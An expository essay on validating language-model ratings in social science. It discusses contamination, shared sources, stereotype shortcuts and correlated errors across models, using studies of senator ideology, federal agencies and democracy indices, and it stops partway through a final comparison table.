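A model that rates how conservative Senator Susan Collins is from her name alone has to rely on what it learned in training. That probably includes news stories about her, her Wikipedia article, and perhaps the ideology scores political scientists have published for her. Agreement between the model's rating and one of those scores therefore has several possible explanations.

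A model's scores for senators can agree with published scores because of contamination, which means that the model learned the published scores themselves. Another explanation is a shared source, where the model never saw the scores but learned from the same newspapers, encyclopedias and reputations as the people who produced them. A third is shortcut inference, where the model applies a group stereotype. If it has learned little about Susan Collins, for example, it may infer her score from the fact that she is a Republican from Maine. Scores inferred this way will agree with the published ones as long as most senators resemble their group.

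A copied score is useless as evidence because it would agree with the original even if the original were wrong. A score based on a stereotype is likely to be wrong for politicians who differ from their group, and they are often the ones a researcher most wants to study. A shared source is harder to judge because it matters for some purposes and not for others. If a model and a panel of experts both learned about a country's courts from the same newspapers, a researcher who needs rough ratings for years the panel never covered can reasonably use the model's, since newspapers contain knowledge about the courts. But citing the model as independent confirmation of the panel would count the same newspapers twice.

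### How much of a correlation a shared source can explain

In this invented example, experts and a model both score countries for press freedom. Let T be how free the press really was, and let S be the part of a country's reputation that has nothing to do with its press, such as goodwill earned by well-run elections. T and S are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The scores are

- experts = 0.6T + 0.6S + noise
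- model = 0.3T + 0.8S + noise

The two noise terms are independent of everything else and just large enough to give each score a total variance of 1. The correlation between the scores is then the sum of the products of their weights:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66

Reputation accounts for 0.48 of the 0.66 correlation between the model and the experts, though many researchers would be pleased with a correlation that high. The model's correlation with actual press freedom is only 0.30, compared with 0.60 for the experts.

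A researcher who assumed that the two scores were equally accurate and had only press freedom in common would estimate that each correlated √0.66, or 0.81, with press freedom. The researcher might also average the scores to reduce error, but here the average would correlate only 0.49 with press freedom. This is worse than the experts' score alone, because the model's score reflects reputation much more than press freedom itself.

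The correlation can't reveal any of this. If the model's weights were 0.8 for T and 0.3 for S, its scores would still correlate 0.66 with the experts' scores, but 0.80 with press freedom. Adding more countries would only make the estimate of 0.66 more precise.

With a measure of reputation (S), a researcher could calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two measures after removing what a third predicts in each. With S removed, the experts and the model would correlate 0.18 / (0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.38. Researchers rarely have a clean measure of reputation, but they can sometimes approximate one. If reputation were the subject of the study, the model would be the better instrument, because it correlates 0.80 with S and the experts correlate only 0.60.

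### Rating senators from memory

US senators are a good test case because political scientists have already measured their ideology in several quite different ways. The most widely used measure, DW-NOMINATE, relies only on roll-call votes, in which each senator's vote is recorded. Roughly, it places every senator and bill in a space, on the assumption that senators are more likely to support bills closer to them, and finds the positions that best reproduce the recorded votes. Political scientists interpret the first dimension as running from liberal to conservative.

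In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5, a model long since surpassed, compare pairs of the 102 senators who served from 2019 to 2021. The prompt gave two senators' names, parties and states and asked which was more liberal, "based on past voting records and statements". If both were Republicans, it asked which was more conservative, because ChatGPT often replied that neither was liberal. ChatGPT judged each of the 5,151 possible pairs three times.

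The researchers turned these choices into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each senator a number λ such that

log(odds that ChatGPT picks senator i over senator j as more conservative) = λᵢ − λⱼ

If one senator's λ is 1 higher than another's, the odds that the first wins a comparison between them are about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. A tie counts as half a win for each. The scales from the three runs were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.997.

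The final scale correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE across all senators, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The overall correlation mostly reflects the distance between the parties. If party accounts for the same share of the variation in both measures, the three correlations imply that this share is roughly 87%. A score based only on each senator's party would then correlate at about 0.93 with DW-NOMINATE. The prompt supplied the parties, so ChatGPT didn't have to remember them.

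O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, got similar results by a more direct method. They asked GPT-3.5 to place every senator who served from 2015 to 2017 on a numerical left-right scale in a single answer, and averaged the results over many shuffled versions of the list. The correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.97 overall, but 0.83 within one party and 0.72 within the other. They attribute much of the overall correlation to the fact that any method can easily separate the parties. They also point out that the model may not need to synthesize much to link a famous name to a political leaning, because so many texts state the link explicitly.

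The correlations within parties are high enough to show that the models used more than party labels. But in Wu and colleagues' study, some of that extra information could have come from the senators' home states. A model with no information about individual senators could still predict that a Republican from Maine is more moderate than one from Texas. A researcher could measure this effect by running the same comparisons with the names removed.

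### The case against copying

Wu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT combined information from many sources and did not just repeat DW-NOMINATE. They concede that the training data include the existing measures, since ChatGPT could define them correctly when asked. Their most direct evidence is that ChatGPT's ranking differs from DW-NOMINATE's by 8.3 places on average, and by much more for some Republicans.

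| Senator | Place by DW-NOMINATE (1 = most conservative) | Place by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Grassley | 48 | 8 |
| Lindsey Graham | 45 | 11 |
| Mitch McConnell | 38 | 2 |

Bernie Sanders is another example. He sometimes votes against the Democrats, so DW-NOMINATE places him closer to the center than his views suggest. ChatGPT ranked him as the most liberal senator, followed by Elizabeth Warren. The same two came out as most liberal in a 2021 survey in which 1,110 political activists compared pairs of senators.

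These differences are convincing evidence that ChatGPT wasn't repeating DW-NOMINATE scores, but they don't show that its own scores are better. Wu and colleagues suggest that it ranked Grassley and the others as so conservative because of their public stances toward Donald Trump and his nominees. If so, the scores partly measure public loyalty to Trump. News coverage may also have affected them, since McConnell led the Senate's Republicans and was constantly in the news. A researcher who used these scores to test whether conservative senators get more press attention might find a relationship that exists because press attention influenced the scores.

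Wu and colleagues also note that ChatGPT rated Joe Manchin, a Democrat who opposes abortion, as more conservative than Collins, a Republican who supports abortion rights. The parties don't overlap in DW-NOMINATE, but they also don't overlap in O'Hagan and Schein's GPT-3.5 scores, which put Manchin and Collins closest to the center, each on their own party's side. The two studies used different years and methods, but the evidence from this overlap seems to depend on how the researcher elicits the scores.

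The partial correlations are more informative. Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scale with DW-NOMINATE, with the activists' judgments, and with CFscores, which infer a politician's ideology from who donates to them. Each partial correlation controls for the other two measures.

| Senators | DW-NOMINATE | Activists' judgments | CFscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Democrats | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
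| Republicans | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.36 |

They conclude that the scale reflects both what senators do and how people see them. The table fits that conclusion and rules out copying from any one of the three measures, but copying from several would produce similar results. If ChatGPT's scale were just an average of three published scores, each would still have a positive partial correlation with it. Only the negative figure for Republicans' CFscores counts against a simple average, and it comes from a few dozen senators.

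The activists' judgments have the highest partial correlation overall, which is what a shared source would produce. Activists and ChatGPT both learned about senators largely from the news, so they could agree even if none of the survey's results had reached the training data. The smaller partial correlation with DW-NOMINATE is probably better evidence about senators' behavior, because DW-NOMINATE scores are computed from roll-call votes, which don't depend on what journalists write.

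The strongest argument against copying comes from a scale that had no published version. Wu and colleagues built it by having ChatGPT judge which senator in each pair was more likely to support gun control. Mark Kelly, a centrist Democrat whose wife survived an assassination attempt, ranked among the strongest supporters, while Sanders ranked in the middle of his party. Among Republicans, the scale explained about 21% of the variation in the National Rifle Association's grades for politicians, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. A party stereotype can't explain differences within a party. But the grades are public, so ChatGPT could have learned them.

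The model could not have learned the votes on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun law that the Senate passed in June 2022, because its training data ended in September 2021. Fifteen Republicans voted for the law, and the gun control scale predicted which ones, even after the researchers accounted for DW-NOMINATE. The analysis included only 45 senators, so the estimate is very imprecise. The coefficient is 21.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 38.

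This is good evidence that the gun control scale contains real information about how senators behave, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT got that information. Pat Toomey, whom the scale ranked as the Republican most supportive of gun control, had publicly backed background checks, and many articles must have mentioned it. ChatGPT could have picked up his reputation from those articles, and an accurate reputation is good evidence for predicting votes. The result also provides little evidence about the general ideology scale, which had the correlation of 0.967.

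As a different check, O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 score up to 250 tweets by each senator and compared the average with the score it had given the senator's name. When the model first set aside tweets with no ideological content and explained its reasoning, the correlation was 0.94 across all senators, though lower within each party. GPT-4 also gave sensible scores to invented conversations. In one, a student mentions that he saw people planting vegetables in the community gardens. His father mutters "these people" and, when asked what he means, answers that he goes to work every day and this is what he sees. The training data could not have contained the right scores for these conversations. The models can evidently recognize ideology in a text, but this doesn't show that they did anything similar when given only a name.

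### When reputation is what the researcher wants

*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) applies the method of the senator study, which Wu also led, to a question for which reputation is the right thing to measure. It examines the mass layoffs that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency began in early 2025. Political scientists suspected that the department was targeting agencies it saw as liberal. The latest expert survey of agencies' ideology dated from 2014, and a new one would have been unreliable because experts would already know which agencies had lost staff.

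Wu had three open models, all released before the layoffs, compare 123 federal agencies in pairs and choose which one "is perceived to be more liberal", so the question was explicitly about reputation. The models' scores correlated 0.80 to 0.90 with the 2014 survey, in which more than 1,500 federal executives took part. On each model's scores, agencies with a more liberal reputation were more likely to have had layoffs, after accounting for budget and staff.

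Wu describes scores of this kind, including those for senators, as much closer to measures of perception than of behavior. That is an advantage for predicting the layoffs. Officials who choose targets by reputation may be wrong about an agency, and a score with the same error will predict their choices better than an accurate one. Three of the five agencies that one model rated most conservative are military bodies. All three ratings might come from a stereotype about the armed forces, but officials may well hold the same stereotype, so it could still help predict their choices.

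The same scores would be a poor choice for studying what agencies actually do. Wu acknowledges that training data lack the inside knowledge that experts bring to a survey, and that a model may misjudge agencies that few people write about. A model might score an obscure agency mostly from its name. Wu also built a new scale of how far people see each agency as a producer of knowledge, and it predicted layoffs too. But there is no existing measure to compare this scale with, so the good results for ideology support it only indirectly.

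### Countries rated from memory

Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT-5 rate 21 features of democracy, giving it only a country and a year. The rank correlations between its ratings and the experts' average ranged from 0.56 to 0.83. The researchers doubt that contamination explains this agreement, because GPT-5 mini, which has much less room to store facts, reproduced overall democracy scores almost as well.

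They make a related argument about their roughly 1,000 text-labeling tasks. If the models were reproducing memorized labels, the older but larger GPT-4o should have done better than the tiny GPT-5 nano, and it didn't. In the same comparison on the country ratings, GPT-4o did better.

| Model | Accuracy on supplied texts | Average correlation on country ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 0.65 |
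| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 0.71 |

The researchers' own reasoning implies that the country ratings depend heavily on stored knowledge, which is expected because the prompt contained no evidence. That knowledge might be of each country's history rather than the experts' scores. The test covered up to 10,000 combinations of country and year, with up to 210,000 scores, and GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorized most of them. The researchers tested for contamination by comparing data from before and after the models' training cut-offs, but they used labeled texts for this, not the country ratings.

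Shared sources are a more likely problem. Experts who rate the press of 1823 have to rely on histories, and GPT-5 probably learned from many of the same histories or from texts that summarize them. Averaging several experts' ratings cancels the errors unique to each expert but keeps the errors they share, so a model that had mainly learned countries' reputations would do well against the average. This could explain why GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' average than a typical expert's were, even if GPT-5 knew no more than the experts.

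Stereotypes about regions and periods could also produce agreement. Most rich democracies of 1990 had a freer press than most monarchies of 1830, so a model could put many of these cases in roughly the right order without knowing much about any of them. A researcher studying whether coups reduce press freedom needs ratings that change at the right time within a country, so the correlation across years within each country would be a much better check than the correlation across all cases.

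Asirvatham and colleagues also had GPT rate countries' values from memory. The ratings correlated well with the World Values Survey, an international poll, and the researchers describe GPT as having expert-level knowledge of each country's culture. A shared source is less of a worry here than with expert ratings, because people can report their own values without relying on news coverage. But GPT could still have drawn on the survey's published results, or on widespread stereotypes about, say, religious and secular countries that may be roughly accurate. Eriksson and colleagues' four models did poorly at estimating where a given behavior was more acceptable, so success on a few broad values may not extend to narrower ones.

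### When a second model agrees

A researcher who doubts GPT's country ratings might have another company's model rate the same countries. Agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same text. In Wu's study of federal agencies, the scores from Mistral's and Microsoft's models correlated 0.92 with each other, but only 0.80 and 0.82 with the expert survey. The two models' scores still have a partial correlation of about 0.77 after controlling for the survey. Some of this remaining agreement may be accurate, since reputations can change in a decade and surveys contain errors of their own. Still, it shows how much two models can have in common that the reference measure doesn't account for.

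Tests with known answers show more clearly that models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the two models came from different companies.

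Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to the way social scientists use models. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and treated the difference as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how closely the models' own errors are related, because the same human rating was subtracted from both models' ratings. If the person rated a résumé too low, both models will appear to have rated it too high. If the two models' own errors were independent and as variable as the person's, subtracting the same human rating would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.5.

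Two accurate models also often agree because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

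Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after accounting for accuracy. For example, one model in the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. If researchers use one model's scores as the reference measure for other models, the model most like the reference will likewise tend to look the most valid.

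Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent models is

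k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine models this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right for 90.9% of them. By Kohli's calculation, nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, and unanimous answers are probably more reliable on clearer tasks. But when all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all the pairs. The models all seem to apply too broad a definition of contradiction, and adding another model that does the same wouldn't reveal the problem.

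Choosing models from different families is the obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it made little difference. They studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false statements, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both will accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

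Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted the same false statement. They studied 15 open models and used two methods to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family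 (8.4%).

A second model is still worth running on country ratings, because when the two models clearly disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a person can check those cases. The researcher also needs evidence that neither model could have learned from the same texts as the experts, even when the models agree.

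## Testing whether agreement survives without recall

Researchers can seldom inspect a model's training data, but they can set up comparisons where remembered scores would not help. This matters because models memorize some of their training text word for word. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) gave GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills proposed in Congress. It completed 344 of them exactly. When the researchers instructed it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. Of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, it completed 60 exactly without such an instruction and 73 with one.

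*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could also recall the exact values of major economic indicators from before their training cut-offs. The values they recalled seemed randomly spread across dates and types of data, so a few spot checks could easily miss the memorization.

A model can remember a text without using a remembered answer. Ludwig and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict from each description whether the bill had passed, and it was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Always answering "fails" would have been right more often, 92.6% and 94.0% of the time, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate. Ludwig and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's accuracy to its training data, but the accuracy isn't evidence that it knew what had happened to the bills. The completions are still good evidence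 that it had seen many of them.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found clearer signs that a model used its memory of later events, which is known as look-ahead bias. They gave Llama 2 transcripts of earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Ludwig and colleagues cite over 25% for the same experiment. Sarkar and Vafa also had a model pick the winners of elections to the House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. In races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which should be close to coin tosses, it was right 70 to 80% of the time.

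Memory helped a lot in these forecasting tasks because the supplied text didn't contain the answer. When a model rates a message for politeness, the evidence is in the message, so remembering someone's rating of it would add much less. Rating a country from its name alone is closer to forecasting. The tests below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

### New ratings of new items

The best protection against recall is to collect new human ratings of items that nobody has rated before, because a model can't have learned scores that didn't exist when it was trained. Conde and colleagues recommend this check for word ratings, and advise researchers who have no human ratings to collect them for a representative sample of several thousand words.

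To rule out copying, both the ratings and the items have to be new. In Conde and colleagues' example, a model that had memorized one of the two published sets of human familiarity ratings would correlate 0.79 with the other, and probably about as well with new ratings of the same words.

A model may do worse on new words because they tend to be rarer than those on the published lists, and not because it recalled the published ratings. To control for rarity, a researcher could have the same people rate 200 published words and 200 new ones that are equally common. If the model's correlations with the ratings were 0.80 for the published words and 0.70 for the new ones, the difference would be just large enough to be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02), and recall would be the leading explanation. The 0.70 would also be the more useful figure, because researchers need a model's scores for words that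 people haven't already rated.

Speeches and other texts don't have to be recent if no one has rated them before. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a random sample from a known collection avoids the leakage problem, because the texts in the sample are no more likely to be in the training data than the rest. If a researcher draws 300 speeches at random from the ten thousand to be scored and has people rate them for the first time, the result is a fair estimate of agreement for all ten thousand. Using 300 speeches with published ratings is less safe, because the model may have memorized the scores for just those 300.

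### Data released after the training cut-off

Published scores are nearly as good as unpublished ones if they appeared after the model's training cut-off. Conde and colleagues caution that outsiders can't verify the cut-off a company reports. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using an open model, because the downloaded file can't contain anything published after its release. The researcher also has to turn off web search, or the model may look the scores up.

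Asirvatham and colleagues tested for recall in their collection of labeled datasets from Hugging Face using successive GPT models with cut-offs from 2021 to 2024. They compared each model's accuracy on datasets posted before its cut-off with its accuracy on datasets posted afterward. No model had a statistically significant difference in accuracy or F1.

They found the same with film reviews from Metacritic, where GPT-5 predicted each reviewer's score out of 100. A review and its score appear together online, so memorization seems especially likely here. Yet the correlation didn't fall for reviews from the two half-year periods after the June 2024 cut-off.

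These results make it very unlikely that recall is the main reason for the models' accuracy on supplied texts, but the Hugging Face comparison could miss a smaller effect. The standard deviation of accuracy across tasks was roughly 18 percentage points, judging by the interquartile range. If 60 of the 338 datasets had appeared after a model's cut-off, the estimated difference would be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, even if the results for each dataset were independent.

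Relying on upload dates may hide part of the effect of recall. Asirvatham and colleagues dated each dataset by its first appearance on Hugging Face, and they acknowledge that some may have been public elsewhere earlier. They inspected a sample and found no widespread evidence of easily accessible earlier copies. But suppose that recall adds 10 points to a model's accuracy on any dataset in its training data, and that 40% of the datasets posted after the cut-off had been public before it. If every dataset public before the cut-off was in the training data, the apparent drop in accuracy would be 6 points instead of 10. If only half of them were, the drop would be 3 points, which is probably too small for the comparison to detect.

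Later datasets may also be easier or harder than earlier ones. Sarkar and Vafa warn that equal performance before and after a cut-off doesn't rule out look-ahead bias, because the later cases may be more predictable. Two models with different cut-offs allow a better comparison, as in this invented example.

| Datasets posted | Older model, cut-off 2021 | Newer model, cut-off 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
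| Before both cut-offs | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Between the cut-offs | 68% | 82% | 14 points |

The newer model is better on everything, but its lead is 4 points larger on the datasets that only it could have seen. Both models labeled the same datasets, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. Recall is therefore a likely explanation for the extra 4 points.

GPT-5 nano was slightly more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o on supplied texts, which is good evidence that the models don't need recall to do well. It is weaker evidence that the large models don't use any recall, because GPT-4o is also older and worse at reasoning. Even if recall had raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 77%, GPT-5 nano could still have reached 78% by reading the texts better.

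Asirvatham and colleagues give another reason to expect little recall of labels: models mostly remember what appears often in their training data. A model is unlikely to recall one row of a spreadsheet from one website. By the same reasoning, recall is a much greater risk for a well-known index that newspapers and encyclopedias quote every year.

Asirvatham and colleagues' county scores rule out copying more clearly. GPT searched the web to write a report on consumer purchasing in each American county, and rated each report for residents' willingness to borrow money. The researchers collected these ratings before the research group Opportunity Insights released its estimates of credit scores by county. The two measures were strongly related, and GPT could not have found the unreleased estimates in its training data or through web search.

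But willingness to borrow isn't the same as creditworthiness, and both are probably related to income. GPT may have drawn on information about which counties were poor and written different reports about them, so its ratings could have tracked the credit scores without measuring how people feel about debt. A simple test would be to check whether the relationship holds among counties with similar incomes.

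Testing a model on events after its training cut-off does less to rule out recall when the thing being measured changes slowly. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of European parties, given only their names and countries, and turned its answers into a left-right scale. The *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology* reports that, for elections after the model's September 2021 cut-off, the scale correlated about 0.5 with scores based on the parties' manifestos, compared with 0.49 for the earlier elections pooled together. Agreement didn't fall, but most parties' positions change little over a few years, so a model that had memorized their 2019 scores would probably have done well on the 2022 scores too.

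Changes over time are a stricter test. Di Leo and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5's scores moved in the same direction as the established measures from one period to the next, and most of the correlations were indistinguishable from zero. The model may not be the cause, since the established measures mostly didn't agree with one another about changes either. Still, agreement about parties' positions doesn't show that the scores can reliably track how those positions change.

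### Data that were never public

A model is unlikely to have learned reference scores that have never been online, no matter when people made them. For this reason, Pangakis and Wolken took their 27 tasks for GPT-4 from 11 password-protected datasets. GPT-4's median accuracy was 0.85 and its median F1 was 0.707. On nine tasks, it either missed more than half of the texts that belonged in the category or was wrong about more than half of those it put there.

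Pangakis and Wolken suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse than in earlier studies because it couldn't rely on memorized labels, though they say they can't be certain. The tasks may instead have been harder. GPT-5's median accuracy on the public Hugging Face tasks was also 0.85, but we can't tell how much recall contributes to either figure by comparing two models on two sets of tasks. Measuring its contribution would require a single task with labels randomly chosen to be public or private.

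Halterman and Keith tested codebooks on a few datasets that differed in how exposed they were to the models. They received the Pakistani dataset directly from its creators, and it wasn't available online. The dataset of party manifestos was the most exposed, because the manifestos and the codebook were on the web, although getting the labels for individual sentences required registration. The models did worst on the manifestos, which is mildly reassuring, but that task could have been hard enough to hide a benefit from recall.

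The main risk with private data is that they may be less private than they seem. The labels may be in a password-protected file while the tweets are public, and one of the original researchers may have posted a copy of the labels on a personal website. Ludwig and colleagues consider confidential documents, such as court case notes, a good choice if the researcher can confirm where they have been stored and shared. They also warn that companies may train later models on what users send to closed models. A private test set is therefore safest with an open model run on the researcher's own computer, or with a service whose contract forbids training on the data.

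### Searching the training data

When a model's developers have published its training data, researchers can search that data for the reference scores. More often they search Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that makes up a large part of many models' training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a practical way to do this. The archive grows by about 20 terabytes a month, too much to search in full, so the researchers used a search engine to find test questions that appeared word for word online. They then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed those pages, and compared how the models performed on the questions they had found and on the rest.

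When checking a measure for recall, it is better to search for the item and its score together. A famous speech will be widely available online, but that doesn't matter much unless someone's populism score for it is online too.

Di Leo and colleagues searched 103 releases of Common Crawl for data files from the projects whose scores they had used as reference measures. Most of the hits were PDF files, mainly codebooks and other documentation. The archive also held a few data files, including 51 from a 2017 expert survey of parties, but they report that these mostly contained descriptions of the data, not the scores. They conclude that the risk of contamination was minimal.

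The search could easily have missed copies. It covered particular file types and left out ordinary web pages, and the published script searches only one project's official site. It wouldn't find a table of party scores in an article on another website. GPT-3.5's training data are also secret and may include sources other than Common Crawl. OLMo, a model whose training data are public, would have allowed a proper check, but it didn't follow the instructions well enough to produce usable scores.

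Sarkar and Vafa recommend the more drastic solution of using a model trained only on text from before the period of interest. Such models exist but are much smaller than the leading ones. Even old text can leak information if someone selected it later. For example, an archive that kept news only about companies that survived would give the model a hint about which companies did well.

### Hiding names and dates

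If a researcher has to use texts that may be in the model's training data, they can delete the names, dates and places and check whether the agreement still holds. This works only if the model can't infer the deleted details from the remaining text. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from sections of earnings calls, a model could still identify 70% of the companies. With the dates removed, the years it inferred correlated 0.79 with the true years.

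A useful check is therefore to ask the model to identify each masked text and calculate agreement separately for the texts it gets wrong. If the model's populism scores agree with human ratings equally well whether or not it can name the speaker, memory of the speaker's reputation probably contributes little to the agreement. The texts it can't identify may be shorter or blander, so a somewhat lower correlation for them doesn't prove that the model relied on recall.

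Masking can also remove legitimate evidence, such as the city in a speech that attacks "the bankers of Frankfurt". Human raters should therefore read the same masked version as the model. Masking can't be used for scores based on a name alone, because it would leave nothing to score.

### Altered and invented items

Changing an item so that its right answer changes can reveal whether a model is repeating a memorized answer. Ludwig and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. The arithmetic is equally hard, but only the first formula is common in training data.

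Signal stripping, which removes the evidence for an attribute from a text, uses the same idea. Suppose people give a well-known speech 80 for populism and a rewritten version 30. A model that gives the rewritten version 30 must have responded to the changes. A model that gives it 60 may have recognized the original, but it may also be less sensitive than people to the changes. To tell these apart, the researcher can rewrite some unpublished speeches in the same way. If the model's scores fall by 50 points for the unpublished speeches and only 20 for the well-known one, recognition is the better explanation.

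Invented items avoid recall even more completely, and they take little effort to produce if a model writes them, but they are likely to be too easy to rate. A speech written to be populist will probably be populist in every paragraph, so good agreement on such speeches is weak evidence about real ones. Even if a model can rate an invented country from a description of its newspapers, it may still have rated the real countries from memory.

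### Asking the model to recite the data

Completion prompts, like the ones with half a bill, are the easiest test to run, but they give the weakest evidence when the model fails to complete the text, because it may have learned from the text without being able to recite it. Conde and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can produce false negatives.

Completion tests can also produce false positives. One of Ludwig and colleagues' example bills would revise the boundary of Crater Lake National Park in Oregon. If the first half of its description ends at "Crater", anyone who knows American parks has a fair chance of completing the rest without having seen the bill. A useful control is to run the same prompt on bills from after the model's training cut-off. If the model completes 3% of the old bills and 1% of the new ones, lucky guesses probably account for about a third of its successes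 on the old bills.

When a measure is being checked, the model's ability to recall the scores matters more than its ability to complete the text. To test recall, the researcher can give the model a few rows of the published dataset and ask for the next one, or name a country and year and ask for the exact published figure. If the answer is correct to the third decimal place, the model was almost certainly trained on the data.

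*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) develops this into a test of whether recall affects the results. The first step is to find out what the model remembers when it has no other evidence. In an example from the slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a later version of the work, the model has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown" when asked whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on July 29, 2020. It gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The recall score is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down", so it is high when the model gives "unknown" a low probability.

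The second step is to test whether the model's ordinary forecasts, made from news, are better when the recall score is high. The researchers estimate

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × recall + β₃ × forecast × recall + error

If β₃ is positive, the forecasts predict the outcome better in cases the model seems to remember. According to the slides of a conference *Discussion* of the work, the relationship between forecasts and stock returns was stronger by about 32% of its usual size when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. In data from after the cut-off, the interaction was not significant.

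The same test would work for country ratings. The expert score would be the outcome, the model's rating would be the forecast, and the recall score would come from prompting the model for the published figure. A positive β₃ would not prove copying, though, because models have more information about famous countries, which could make them better both at recalling the published scores and at judging the countries independently. A comparison with scores released after the cut-off would help to separate recall from independent judgement.

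Fine-tuning can also hint at whether a model has already seen the human ratings. Conde and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning on 2,000 ratings hardly improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn English words. They suggest that the ratings may already have been in the model's training data, or that it may simply have learned English very well.

### A study that also deals with shared sources

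These tests are much better at ruling out copied scores than at ruling out shared sources. A new panel of experts could rate countries' press freedom after the model's cut-off and still rely on the same newspapers as the model. Di Leo and colleagues concede that the GPT-3.5 scores in their own study reflect parties' reputations more than their policies, and that the model and the experts may have similar biases.

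To deal with both problems, a study needs a new reference measure from people with direct knowledge. For press freedom, a researcher could interview working journalists in 100 countries about specific events in 2024, such as whether an official had pressed their editor to drop a story. The model, with a training cut-off in 2025 and web search turned off, would rate press freedom in 2024 from the countries' names alone. The interviews would take place after the cut-off and stay private, so the model couldn't have copied the answers.

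The researcher would also ask people who follow foreign news, but have no special knowledge of these countries, to rate them from their names. These ratings would be a rough measure of reputation. A published expert index would be the fourth measure.

In the invented example of shared sources, the model and the experts correlated 0.66 whether the model's score was mostly reputation (0.3T + 0.8S) or mostly press freedom (0.8T + 0.3S). Comparing the model's scores with the journalists' answers and the news readers' ratings could distinguish these cases. Suppose the journalists' answers are 0.7T plus noise and the news readers' ratings are 0.3T + 0.8S plus noise. The expected correlations are then as follows.

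| Measures compared | Model mostly tracks reputation | Model mostly tracks press freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Model and experts | 0.66 | 0.66 |
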